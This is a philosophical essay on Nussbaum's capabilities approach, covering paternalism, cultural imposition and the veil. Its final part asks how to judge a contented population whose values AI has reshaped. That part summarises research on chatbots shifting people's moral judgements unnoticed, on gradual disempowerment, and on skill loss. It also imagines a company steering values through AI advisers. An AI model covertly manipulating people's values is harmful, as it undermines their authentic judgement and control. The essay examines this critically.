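- **Paternalism** means overriding people for their own benefit. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All*, adds that the person who interferes distrusts the other's ability to look after her own interests. The government would be paternalistic if it fined a woman who went on asking her husband's permission because she thought it right.
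- **Partiality between conceptions of the good** means that the state favours some views of what makes a life worth living over others. The government would be partial if it justified the law by announcing that independent women lead better lives than obedient ones, even if it fined nobody.
- **Cultural imposition** means that a more powerful society presses its values on another. A foreign donor might be guilty of this if it refused to fund Ansa's clinic until the law passed.

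### How Nussbaum makes room for disagreement

Nussbaum's early work was openly perfectionist, meaning she thought some ways of living were objectively better and believed institutions could promote them. Some critics said she was imposing her own idea of flourishing. Others said that if she knew what flourishing was, she should care whether people actually flourished, not just whether they could. She moved towards the first group and adopted Rawls's political liberalism, the view that a state should not base its principles on any one full account of how to live.

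Nussbaum's main protection against paternalism is to make opportunities the goal and let each adult decide whether to use them. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, believe that taking part in politics is wrong, but according to Nussbaum they support other citizens' right to vote. Unlike compulsory voting, that right does not require them to violate their convictions. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagined a man who would rather have help building a temple than have enough to eat. Nussbaum could accept his choice to go hungry for the temple, but she would insist that society also enable him to eat.

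The items on the list are also general, so countries can secure the same capability in different ways. The United States Constitution mostly restricts what the government may do. The Indian Constitution specifies what citizens shall be free to do and allows special programmes for women and the lower castes, and amendments to it reserve a third of the seats on village councils for women. Nussbaum does set limits on how countries may fill in the details. She prefers the Indian approach, because a woman whose family threatens her with violence if she goes out to vote gains little from a government that merely leaves her alone.

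Nussbaum offers the list as a political minimum. It leaves open whether there is a god and what people should do with their lives once the thresholds are secure. Rawls called such a set of principles a "module". Catholics, Buddhists and atheists can each attach it to the rest of their beliefs for their own reasons, which is how Nussbaum hopes to reach an overlapping consensus. People can also argue for changing the list, as the women who wanted land did.

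Nussbaum answers the charge of cultural imposition by separating justifying the list from enforcing it. She thinks the list is justified for every country, but would allow military or economic sanctions only in response to grave crimes against humanity. In all other cases, she would limit its supporters to persuasion. The donor who withheld money for the clinic would be breaking this rule, although Nussbaum would agree with the donor about the law.

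Persuasion can still be one-sided. Gasper reports that Thanh-Dam Truong, who draws on East Asian and feminist thought, objects to "vertical" persuasion, which could wipe out cultural differences, and wants dialogue in which both sides change. Nussbaum did change her mind about property, but Jaggar's complaint about who has the final say applies here too. *Political Morality and Culture*, a review essay on Nussbaum's book, points out that philosophers usually assume, without argument, that their ideas about justice apply across cultures. Nussbaum at least makes the claim openly, so people in other countries can dispute it.

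### Hamida Khala and the veil

Hamida Khala, the Pakistani woman who regretted giving up the veil but opposed making it compulsory, shows what it means to let each person decide whether to use a capability. She thought unveiled women had trouble mainly because of how men behaved, and that men should restrain themselves instead of taking the choice away from other women.

A woman's choice about whether to wear a veil concerns functioning, while the question of whether the law should require every woman to wear one concerns capability. Nussbaum does not object to a woman who wears a veil, stays at home and believes that other women should do the same, as long as the law leaves the others free to disagree.

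The same reasoning counts against banning the veil. Turkey for many years barred women from wearing headscarves in universities and government buildings. A student there who wanted to cover her hair lost a choice, just as a woman who wants to go bareheaded loses one where veiling is compulsory. In *Veiled Threats*, Nussbaum appeals to an American tradition of exempting religious minorities from some general laws, and cites George Washington's letter assuring the Quakers that he would not make them serve in the army. A standard that permitted only the choices secular liberals make would give no reason to protect the veil.

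Abu-Lughod, in *The Muslim Woman*, warns against treating the veil as a sign that a woman lacks agency. She criticises Western feminists for assuming that an individual's desires must conflict with her society's expectations. Khala's case supports this criticism, since she wanted what convention asked of her. But the criticism also raises a difficulty for Nussbaum, who has to ask whether a veiled woman could take the veil off without being punished. The woman may never have thought of veiling as one option among several, and may find the question as odd as being asked whether she is free to stop loving her children. Nussbaum still needs an answer, because other women in her community may want to stop veiling.

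Some women want to restrict everyone. Nussbaum considers Iran, where women who had known other ways of life seemed to campaign for general restrictions. She thinks it extremely unlikely that they foresaw or wanted the repression that followed. She may be right about most of them, but if one of them foresaw the repression and wanted it anyway, Nussbaum's filter would still discount her wish.

### Who can join the consensus

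Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for a society that already had democratic institutions, and he drew the shared ideas from those institutions. Nussbaum wants agreement across the whole world, where many governments reject those ideas. More than 160 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, suspects that many of them support it only in words. Nussbaum describes the consensus as something people may reach in the future.

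Katzer asks whether any of her methods could produce the liberal items on the list, such as freedom of conscience, non-discrimination and equal political rights, from a view of what makes a life good.

- Nussbaum once proposed studying the stories that different cultures tell about human life. Many of these stories approve of inequality. The Roman historian Livy reports a fable that compares society to a body in which every part has its proper place. Friedrich Nietzsche admired people who had mastery over those with weaker wills, and if he was right about the good life, most people could never have one.
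- She also proposed asking what a life must contain for us to recognise it as human. But people who live under dictatorships are plainly human, so this question would put the threshold at little more than survival.
- A dialogue between cultures could produce liberal rights, but only because Nussbaum asks the participants to start from human dignity. In its modern sense, dignity already implies that everyone has equal worth.

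Katzer concludes that the liberal items come from a moral belief about equality, which Nussbaum shares with other liberals, and not from studying the good life. He does not object to starting from equal worth. This makes the charge of partiality between conceptions of the good less serious for these items, because a man can believe that the best life is one of command and still accept that he may not force others to serve him. But people who think that some human beings are born with a higher worth than others cannot join the consensus.

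Rawls limited the consensus to "reasonable" views, which he defined partly by how people form their beliefs. Nussbaum prefers an ethical test, respect for other citizens, so that people with poorly supported beliefs can still take part. But al-Gharbi (2016), in *Epistemological Pluralism, Cognitive Liberalism & Authentic Choice*, suspects that her version is more parochial than Rawls's.

Other critics describe people whom the list would leave out. The political theorist Eric Nelson suggests a celibate who thinks sexual satisfaction is sinful (Nussbaum lists opportunities for it under bodily integrity), a misanthrope who sees no value in company, and a person who thinks laughter expresses hatred. Nelson complains that the celibate might have to help pay for somebody else's Viagra. Claassen and Düwell, who also doubted that dignity could determine the list, invented a "Humourless Warrior" who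 likes to fight and asks why he should pay for other people's play when nobody pays for his aggression.

Begon thinks Nussbaum can answer most of these critics. People can agree that something matters in other people's lives without wanting it in their own, and taxpayers regularly fund things they will never use. The Warrior threatens the consensus only if he thinks play could not be an important part of any reasonable life. Nelson's celibate is a harder case, since a person who thinks something sinful usually thinks it sinful for everyone. He could still accept that the state should leave sex to each person's conscience, but he would probably not agree that a dignified life requires the opportunity for it.

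### Lives of obedience

Choice is on the list as part of practical reason, and it also appears in the rule that people may decline to use the other capabilities. Nussbaum concedes that her notion of practical reason is normative, and that its emphasis on critical thinking does not reflect how many people actually use their reason. For example, a woman who has never questioned her parents' religion may think hard every day about how to live by it.

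Some lives of obedience fit the list easily. A nun who vows to obey her superior uses practical reason when she takes the vow, and she keeps that capability as long as she is free to leave. The list fits less well with communities whose members think that the most important commitments should not be up to them. Young people in such a community may not expect to choose their religion or spouse. If the state teaches them about alternatives and guarantees them a safe way out, those who stay will have chosen to. Their elders may feel that this changes what the community shares, much as a marriage that either partner can end differs from one that neither can, even if the couple stay together.

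A state can be neutral in its reasons without being neutral in its effects. Suppose a closed religious community has 1,000 members, each generation would exactly replace itself if nobody left, and 2 per cent of each generation leaves. After three generations, 941 members remain. If schooling and a legal right to leave raise that share to 20 per cent, 512 remain, even though no official has called the community's way of life inferior or told anyone to go.

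Rawls accepted that a just state could not avoid effects of this kind. Nussbaum judges the result by what happens to each person, and the people who left were exercising their own freedom. She is very sceptical of cultural rights for groups, because every group has a hierarchy and group rights often let its powerful members go on subordinating the rest. This is a good reply to a leader who complains of losing followers, but a weaker one to an ordinary member who wanted to grow old in a community where nearly everyone belonged.

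Johnson objects that practical reason can require people to support things they consider morally wrong. Nussbaum responds by looking for an interpretation of the critics' own traditions that supports the list. Johnson finds this unsatisfactory and dangerously paternalistic, and it does mean that an outsider may end up telling believers what their religion really teaches. He thinks Nussbaum has three options. She could cut the list down to what all reasonable people would accept, or keep the whole list and apply it only where people can accept it. Or she could stop calling herself a political liberal and say openly that the capabilities are valuable, even if some people disagree. Johnson recommends the third option, and adds that governments should apply the list with restraint and with respect for what traditions mean to the people who hold them.

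### Where Nussbaum requires the functioning itself

For adults, Nussbaum makes opportunity the goal. For children, she allows governments to require the functioning itself, and the main example is compulsory schooling. A girl who may skip school whenever she likes will probably not learn to read, so making her attend protects her later capability. Few people would call this objectionable paternalism, because a six-year-old cannot yet judge what she would give up by skipping school.

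Parents may have their own objection to a capability list. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. More schooling would have given the children more options as adults, but the parents feared it would draw them away from the community. A capability list leaves an Amish adult free not to vote, but a state that keeps Amish children in school for longer may still bring the Amish way of life to an end.

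Nussbaum also makes exceptions for adults. According to Begon, Nussbaum thinks governments may sometimes directly promote functioning in health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. She regards health as good in itself, whatever a person chooses, and uses this to defend safety rules and bans on dangerous drugs. She would also often stop adults from permanently giving up a major capability, even voluntarily. Begon's examples of what Nussbaum would prohibit for this reason include voluntary slavery, suicide and female genital cutting.

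A ban on selling oneself into slavery is fairly easy to reconcile with the rest of Nussbaum's view. Unlike a monk who gives up property but can leave the monastery and earn a living, a slave cannot reverse her decision, so the ban protects her later choices. One can defend some drug laws the same way if addiction takes away the power to stop. The claim that health is good whatever a person chooses does not rest on protecting choice. A government that acts on that claim against an informed adult's wishes is paternalistic and also takes a side on what makes a life good.

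Begon does not think dropping these policies would solve the problem. Nussbaum would still have chosen the items on her list because she thinks certain functionings are essential to a good life. She has written that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if nobody ever used them.

### Begon's alternative: control over areas of life

Begon is mainly concerned with people who cannot perform one of the functionings on the list and do not miss it. A celibate monk has the opportunity for sexual satisfaction and declines it, but an asexual person, who feels no sexual desire, cannot have that opportunity for as long as they remain asexual. Begon makes a similar point about autistic people who find it hard to imagine another person's situation, an ability Nussbaum includes under affiliation. Many people in both groups consider their lives complete. One asexual person wrote, "There's nothing to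 fix because we're not broken." To join the consensus, people in these groups would have to agree that something they cannot do is necessary for any dignified life.

The state could offer a treatment and leave them free to refuse it, but the offer would still be insulting if the state made it because they could not live with dignity as they were. Nussbaum calls this kind of insult expressive subordination, "subordination that consists in being publically ranked beneath others", and uses it as an objection to perfectionists. Begon gives the example of an atheist whose government protects worship. The government may do so because worship is essential to a dignified life, or because it is part of some reasonable people's lives. It ranks the atheist below believers only if it acts for the first reason, though the law may be identical in both cases.

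Begon therefore proposes to define a capability differently from Nussbaum, as control over an important area of life. *Policy Without Paternalism* (Begon 2013) had already defended the idea and tested it on hard cases, including voluntary slavery and the amputation of healthy limbs.

| Area of life | Opportunity for a specific functioning | Control over the area |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Being able to eat adequately | Being able to decide how, or whether, to be nourished |
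| Sex | Having opportunities for sexual satisfaction | Having a choice in matters of sexual expression, including the choice of none |
| The senses | Being able to hear, with a cochlear implant if necessary | Being able to have the implant, or to live well as a deaf person with suitable schooling, interpreters and visible traffic signals |

A religious conservative, a free-love hippy and Nelson's celibate could all agree that controlling one's own sexual life is important, though they would use that control very differently. People with unusual needs would also be entitled to more than the chance to become normal, but not to help with just any goal. The philosopher Ian Carter suggests giving a disabled person the cost of an operation in money, to spend as they like. Begon replies that a person entitled to a range of health care is not thereby entitled to a Stradivarius violin.

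Begon accepts that, under her proposal, a consenting adult could choose genital cutting or the removal of a healthy limb, and that the state might have to support such choices. She considers this implication a benefit of liberalism, though she does not defend cutting as people now practise it, on girls and by force. Someone who thinks that certain injuries are too serious for a state to assist will consider the same implication a reason to keep Nussbaum's version.

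Begon's account also needs some view of what is valuable. She admits that we can identify the important areas of life only by considering the valuable things people might do in them. She also relies on choice even more heavily than Nussbaum does. Her proposal helps the asexual person, but not the religious conservative who thinks sex should not be a matter of open choice. Begon answers that people may use their control to enter a life in which they have very little control, and says she is not trying to defend liberalism to people who reject it.

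Control is also harder to measure. A health worker can count the adults in Ansa who can reach and afford a clinic. To count those who control their own health, she would need to know which treatments they want, whether the clinic offers them, and how many options are enough.

### The perfectionist's reply

Perfectionists think the search for neutrality is a mistake, because no one can judge a condition to be bad without some view of the good. Anyone who says the women of Andhra Pradesh were deprived because they lacked clean water, but not because they lacked racehorses, believes that health matters more than racing. Nussbaum argues similarly against Sen where he treats freedom in general as the goal. Factory owners want the freedom to pollute, and husbands in many countries have valued the freedom to have sex with their wives without consent. She says every society with a reasonably just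 conception of politics has to judge some freedoms central, some trivial and some bad.

The perfectionists' claim is too strong. A belief in equal worth is enough to condemn slavery, or a law that gives the vote only to men, without any theory of the good life. But equality cannot explain what is wrong when everyone is deprived alike. A government that forbade games, music and love affairs to all its citizens would be treating them equally. To object, one has to say that these things are worth having. Items such as play and the emotions therefore do depend on a view of the good, but that view can be modest. One need only think that people should be able to have these things, not that those who use them live better lives than those who do not.

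A perfectionist can go further and ask why Nussbaum considers only what people are able to do, and not what they actually do. If all the adults in a town are really able to read, vote and make friends, but none of them do, then on Nussbaum's view nobody is below a threshold and nobody has a complaint. A perfectionist would say that their lives are going badly and that the town should do something about it.

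Nussbaum thinks that a government fails to respect its citizens if it ranks their ways of life. Wall replies in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect* that perfectionist liberals can also give an appealing account of respect. Wall has a point, because a friend who tells a man that he is wasting his talents may respect him more than someone who says nothing. But the man can ignore his friend, while he has to pay taxes and obey the law even when the state judges his way of life to be inferior. That is a reason for the state to adopt only a limited conception of the good, even if perfectionists are right that some ways of life are better than others.

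### What Nussbaum fixes and what she leaves open

Nussbaum's list commits a society to the following:

- Every citizen has equal worth and a claim to all ten capabilities up to the threshold, whether or not she wants them.
- Nobody may use their own freedom, or a group's traditions, to push another person below a threshold.
- Critical reflection on one's own life is one of the ten, so each person must be able to question the way of life she grew up in.
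- Children must acquire the abilities they will need as adults. Adults usually may not give up a major capability for good, and in a few areas, above all health, the state may sometimes override their choices.

It leaves these matters open:

- Which capabilities an adult uses, apart from those exceptions, and what she lives for.
- Why she accepts the list, and whether she has a religion.
- How her country words and secures each item and, within limits, where it sets the threshold.
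- What people do with whatever they have above the threshold.
- Whether a better argument will add an item or remove one.

Under these terms, a man who believes that wives should obey their husbands may say so in public and live that way with a wife who agrees, but he may not enforce her obedience by law, stop her from leaving, or keep their daughter out of school. If he thinks a wife's obedience has value only when she has no alternative, he cannot have the marriage he wants.

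## Judging a population whose values AI has reshaped

Sen and Nussbaum built their standard around people who were poor, ill or dominated. An official who doubted what the widows near Calcutta said about their health could have had a doctor examine them. But a population could be rich, healthy and safe and have AI-reshaped values, meaning values it holds largely because of AI systems that advise it, converse with it, or produce and select its culture. Its members may have gradually come to want what these systems encourage them to want. If they approve of the values they now hold, it is unclear what a doctor, or anyone else, should examine.

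### What is different about this case

The most persuasive examples in the argument from adaptation involved physical deprivation, such as the undernourished child who expects nothing better. Nobody is hungry in the population whose values AI has reshaped, so a critic has to show that comfortable people lack something else they ought to have.

The cause is different too. Elster's fox lost interest in the grapes because he could not reach them. People who talk to an AI system every day may come to want different things through persuasion and habit, even while all their options stay open. But persuasion alone is no reason to object to the change, because people also learn by being persuaded. A government programme persuaded the women of Andhra Pradesh to change their minds, and they were glad of it.

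The change may also reach almost everyone at once. Vasanti could meet women who lived differently, and a visitor from Brell could ask the people of Ansa why women needed permission to leave. If a few AI systems advise the whole world, there may be no outsiders to meet or to ask such questions, and the officials and philosophers who assess the population will have had the same advisers.

Mill described men who taught women to obey and gained from their obedience. A company might likewise reshape a population's values for its own benefit, but those values could also drift without anyone intending it.

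### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how such a drift could happen without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because all three could not run without human work and thinking, and that this reason disappears as AI takes over both.

On one account of culture, ideas, practices and values compete to spread, somewhat as organisms do. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. A recipe or a craft spread because it helped the people who adopted it, and a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This safeguard was weak, and many harmful customs survived. AI could remove the safeguard because it is the first technology that might replace human thought in every part of culture, from writing a song to choosing who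 hears it and discussing it afterwards. An idea could then spread because it is easy for AI systems to process and pass on.

"Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early example of culture that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but AI can produce and test new ideas much faster than people can, which leaves societies less time to learn which ones are dangerous.

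Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which culture stops serving people and may turn against them, from relative disempowerment, in which people enjoy more art and entertainment than ever, most of it machine-made, and have AI companions, advisers and therapists. The contented population falls under relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues call "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry, however, that people would be far less able to steer their culture if it began to go wrong.

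How likely this is remains open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, but they acknowledge that culture shapes what humans want. A culture that trained people to want whatever it produced would be perfectly aligned by this definition. They reply that one can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. That requires a measure of welfare that does not change with the culture, and the capability list is a candidate.

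### Whether a conversation can change a moral judgement

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes.

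For four of the scenes, the chatbot tried to change the participant's mind. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, argued for a stricter view if it was below 5, and picked a direction at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each scene again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later. The averages below come from the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation.

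| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something neutral | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among the 47 participants who returned, the chatbot that argued for leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and the average was 6.81 two weeks later. Views about how much punishment people deserved changed less, and less consistently. Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, although a person can notice such an attempt and still like whoever is making it.

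The study is small, and its design leaves two doubts. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but pushing some people away from the middle would have been a better test. And because the neutral conversations were not about the scenes, we can't tell whether discussing the scenes with a person, or thinking about them for five more minutes, would have had the same effect.

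Still, the same people became stricter about some scenes and more lenient about others, depending on the chatbot's instructions. Two weeks later they presumably gave the new ratings as their own opinion. Asking them whether they stood by those ratings would not have revealed who had chosen the direction of the change.

### A study that counts only the changes people regret

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied ordinary use of AI by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

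Most of their figures concern the *potential* for this. A severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A severe potential for distorted value judgements was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. The potential for some kind of distortion was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

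Users were mostly responsible for this themselves. In the conversations flagged for value judgements, they nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answer. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of approving ratings than average. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would count these conversations as successes.

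Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and distorted value judgements in none. The last result partly reflects their definition, which counted a change in values as distortion only if the user had both taken a value from the AI and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of its influence. If a user thought about the AI's view, adopted it and felt that it authentically represented her values, the instructions classed the change as "genuine moral learning".

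Suppose a chatbot persuades two women that politics is best left to others. One later feels that it talked her into this, and resents it. The other makes the view entirely her own and teaches it to her daughters. Under this rule, only the resentful woman could count. The more completely an AI system reshapes people's values, the less this measure can detect, and a population of complete converts would score zero.

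Sharma and colleagues treated beliefs differently from values. They counted a false belief as distorted even if the user was happy with it, and most of the users with distorted beliefs went on believing them. An outsider can check whether the police are following someone, but has no comparable way to check whether loyalty matters more than honesty. The researchers hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so they had no basis for overruling a user who was satisfied with hers.

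Their choice to require regret is defensible, because without it a father whom a chatbot persuaded to stop hitting his children might count as a victim. They also warn that finding no cases does not show that there were none, since people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they notice. But when the measure is applied to values, it depends on whether people endorse the change, so it gives no grounds for reassurance about a population that approves of what it has become.

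Sharma and colleagues also deliberately measure outcomes rather than capacities. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Losing a skill matters to them only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. An assessor using the capabilities approach would check whether she can still make the judgement herself. The assessor can do this without first deciding whether her present values are authentic.

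### Evidence that people lose skills they hand over

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer and some without. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these three, and the others solved 74 per cent.

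Part of that gap may have been an artefact, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not solve the early problems, and weaker participants could get through with the assistant's help. In the second experiment they tested everybody beforehand, and the gap narrowed to 71 per cent against 77. People who had used the assistant also skipped more problems, though in this experiment the difference could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the assistant again did worse once it was taken away.

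How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may have another cause.

There is less evidence about experienced workers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that showed skill loss directly. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The study was not randomised,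 so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a later Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on such effects as scarce.

Solving fraction problems and performing colonoscopies are very different from deciding how to live. These studies make it plausible that people who hand over moral judgement to AI would get worse at it, but they do not measure that.

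*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts a further step, "preference inversion", in which people who depend on AI stop experiencing this as a loss and come to prefer it, so they do not want the old ability back. The prediction is theoretical and has not yet been observed in any population. If it is right, it undermines Nussbaum's claim that people do not willingly go back. The women she met would have refused an offer to make them illiterate again, but nobody would make the residents of a comfortable country such an offer. They would take one convenient piece of advice after another, without ever having to decide whether to give up their own judgement.

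### The contented country of Tarn

Tarn is an invented country whose people are healthy, well housed and safe, and 97 per cent of adults approve of their lives. For thirty years they have left most moral, political and personal decisions to AI advisers. The adviser tells a resident which job to take, whether a friend deserves forgiveness and how to vote, and she nearly always agrees.

An assessor with Nussbaum's list would find nothing wrong under life, health or bodily integrity. Four other items need a closer look.

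People have always consulted priests, parents and friends, so taking advice does not by itself show that residents lack **practical reason**. To test whether they can reflect critically, the assessor might give them a plan that would defeat their stated aims and see whether they can find the flaw and suggest something better.

To judge **senses, imagination and thought**, the assessor would ask whether a resident can explain a view that her adviser rejects, or imagine a way of life that nobody has recommended to her. Residents read and watch more than their grandparents did, but this is weak evidence that the capability is flourishing, because their advisers choose or make nearly everything they read and watch.

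**Affiliation** is harder to assess. When two friends in Tarn quarrel, one friend's adviser writes an apology and the other's writes the reply. The friendship survives, but each friend may know little about what the other felt. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The assessor would ask whether the friends could settle a quarrel without their advisers.

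**Control over one's environment** includes taking an effective part in political decisions. Everyone in Tarn has the right to vote, and most do. But if they all follow the same adviser, their votes may reflect a single opinion. The assessor needs to know whether residents could vote differently, and whether the government would act differently if they did.

The answers depend on which of four versions of Tarn she is visiting.

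| Invented figures | Abilities unused | Abilities decayed | Institutions unresponsive | Only values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who approve of their lives | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Adults who usually decide for themselves | 4% | 4% | 4% | 70% |
| Adults who can find the flaw in a plan | 90% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Adults who can settle a quarrel without an adviser | 85% | 35% | 85% | 85% |
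| Government changes course when most voters want it to | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

#### Abilities intact but unused

Most residents of this Tarn could run their own lives but prefer not to, like a person who has food in the house but chooses to fast. The assessor finds no shortfall in practical reason among the 90 per cent who can find the flaw in a plan. The other 10 per cent have a claim to help whether or not they want it.

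Nussbaum makes opportunity the goal for adults, and these adults can go back to planning their own lives at any time. This is a reply to the possible objection that a life lived on somebody else's plan falls short, whatever else it contains, because practical reason is supposed to be part of every other capability.

The verdict may not last. Nussbaum says that people can lose an ability they never exercise, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this could begin quickly, so an assessor should repeat the tests every few years. She should also look at the schools, because a child who has had an adviser since the age of four has never developed the abilities that her parents are neglecting. Nussbaum thinks governments may require children to practise what they will need as adults, so Tarn would owe its children lessons in which they have to make up their own minds.

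#### Abilities decayed

In this population, three-quarters of adults cannot find the flaw in a plan, so they fall below the threshold for practical reason. Because they lack the internal capability, leaving them free to decide for themselves does not give them the combined capability. They fall below the threshold whether or not they approve of their condition.

A defender of Tarn could compare the advisers to glasses. A short-sighted woman has the capability to see even if she would be helpless without her glasses, and the people of Tarn make excellent plans as long as their advisers are switched on. The objection is serious because capabilities have always depended partly on things outside the person.

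Whether the assessor should let a woman use the adviser during the test depends on what the adviser does. If it explains the reasons for a plan so that she can follow them and sometimes reject them, it helps her judge for herself, much as glasses help her see for herself, and the assessor should allow it. If it only announces the result, she has a good plan but cannot assess it. If she then asks the same adviser whether the plan is sound, she is still leaving it to reflect on her life for her.

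The verdict does not require the government to take away residents' advisers, which would probably upset most of them. Following Terlazzo's example of the grandmother and granddaughter, Tarn could offer older people optional practice and give children the abilities before they settle into a life without them. Nussbaum would often stop an adult from permanently giving up a major capability, but this helps little when the capability has faded over thirty years without anyone deciding to give it up.

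#### Abilities intact but institutions unresponsive

The residents of this Tarn think well, but their thinking has no effect on how their country is run. Kulveit and colleagues explain how a state might get into this condition. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend their political rights. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

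The loss is hard to see in a contented country, because the government seldom does anything that people dislike. Suppose that over ten years it decides 200 questions and does what the majority wants on 190 of them. On the other 10, the government never gives way, and public opinion shifts to its side within a few months, after the advisers have explained the official position. Agreement between a people and its government is therefore poor evidence that the people are in control. The assessor has to look at the few cases where they disagreed and see which side changed its position.

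If we always judge the people, every adult in Tarn falls below the threshold for political control, even those who reason best. Teaching them more would not help, because they lack a government that responds to them.

#### Values changed, with every capability above its threshold

In the last version of Tarn, most residents decide for themselves and the government answers to them. (As in any country, a few fail each test and have the usual claims.) Only their values have changed. Their grandparents believed that adults should earn their living, keep some things private and look after ageing parents at home. After decades of conversation with AI systems, today's residents believe none of this. They have thought about it, they know how their grandparents lived, and they prefer their own way.

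Nussbaum's list gives no grounds for objecting to a population just because AI has reshaped its values. As *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) notes, the capabilities approach does not derive its norms from an idea of human nature, so becoming unlike one's ancestors is not in itself a loss.

There is a good case for this restraint. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If we treated large changes in values as damage, we would have to condemn the people who gave up slavery and the subjection of women. Neither the grandparents nor a philosopher from outside the population has special authority over what the grandchildren should care about.

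But the list of capabilities may seem to leave out something that matters. Suppose a company steered the whole change because people without private lives or parents to look after spend more on its products. Many people would say the company had wronged the population, even if every resident can read, vote and criticise a plan. They would be right, though two replies weaken this objection without fully answering it.

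One possibility is that the capabilities list applies after all. If the residents were told what the company did and many of them then abandoned their new values, they had been reflecting on their lives without the fact that mattered most, and it is doubtful that they were above the threshold for practical reason. If the company alone decides what the advisers promote, it is also doubtful that the residents have political control. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which draws on Sen and Nussbaum, asks whether people can refuse or leave, revise their ends and take part in governing the systems that structure their choices. Tarn would be harder to object to if it met all those conditions.

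The other reply is that a capability list measures people's condition, and someone can wrong a person without leaving her deprived. A man who reads his neighbour's letters wrongs her even if she never finds out and can still do everything she could before. Rules against deception and manipulation deal with wrongs of this kind, and a country needs them as well as a list of capabilities.

In the remaining case, Tarn's residents have learned how their values arose, would keep them, and control the systems that advise them. Nussbaum's list then rightly provides no grounds for criticizing those values. The drawback is that a population could become shallow, lose its interest in art or forget how to be serious, and remain above all ten thresholds. A perfectionist would call that a decline. Nussbaum can agree in private, but her position doesn't allow her to make that judgment on behalf of a state.

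### Running the filters for adaptive preferences

Suppose the people of Tarn vote on whether everyone should have the capability for practical reason, and nearly all of them say it is unnecessary. The filters for adaptive preferences were meant for deciding whether to count such an opinion.

Elster's test for sour grapes fits badly because nothing was out of reach. If a company set out to make people dependent, it manipulated them, but if the preference grew out of millions of helpful suggestions, nobody intended it. Elster's requirement that a person be free both to do something and not to do it is more useful. Kulveit and colleagues expect that doing without AI will become harder as more of social life passes through it. If a resident's bank, employer and friends can reach her only through her AI adviser, her wish to keep it may come from necessity. Under Colburn's test, she would learn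 how she came by the wish, but she may reply that her adviser persuaded her and was right.

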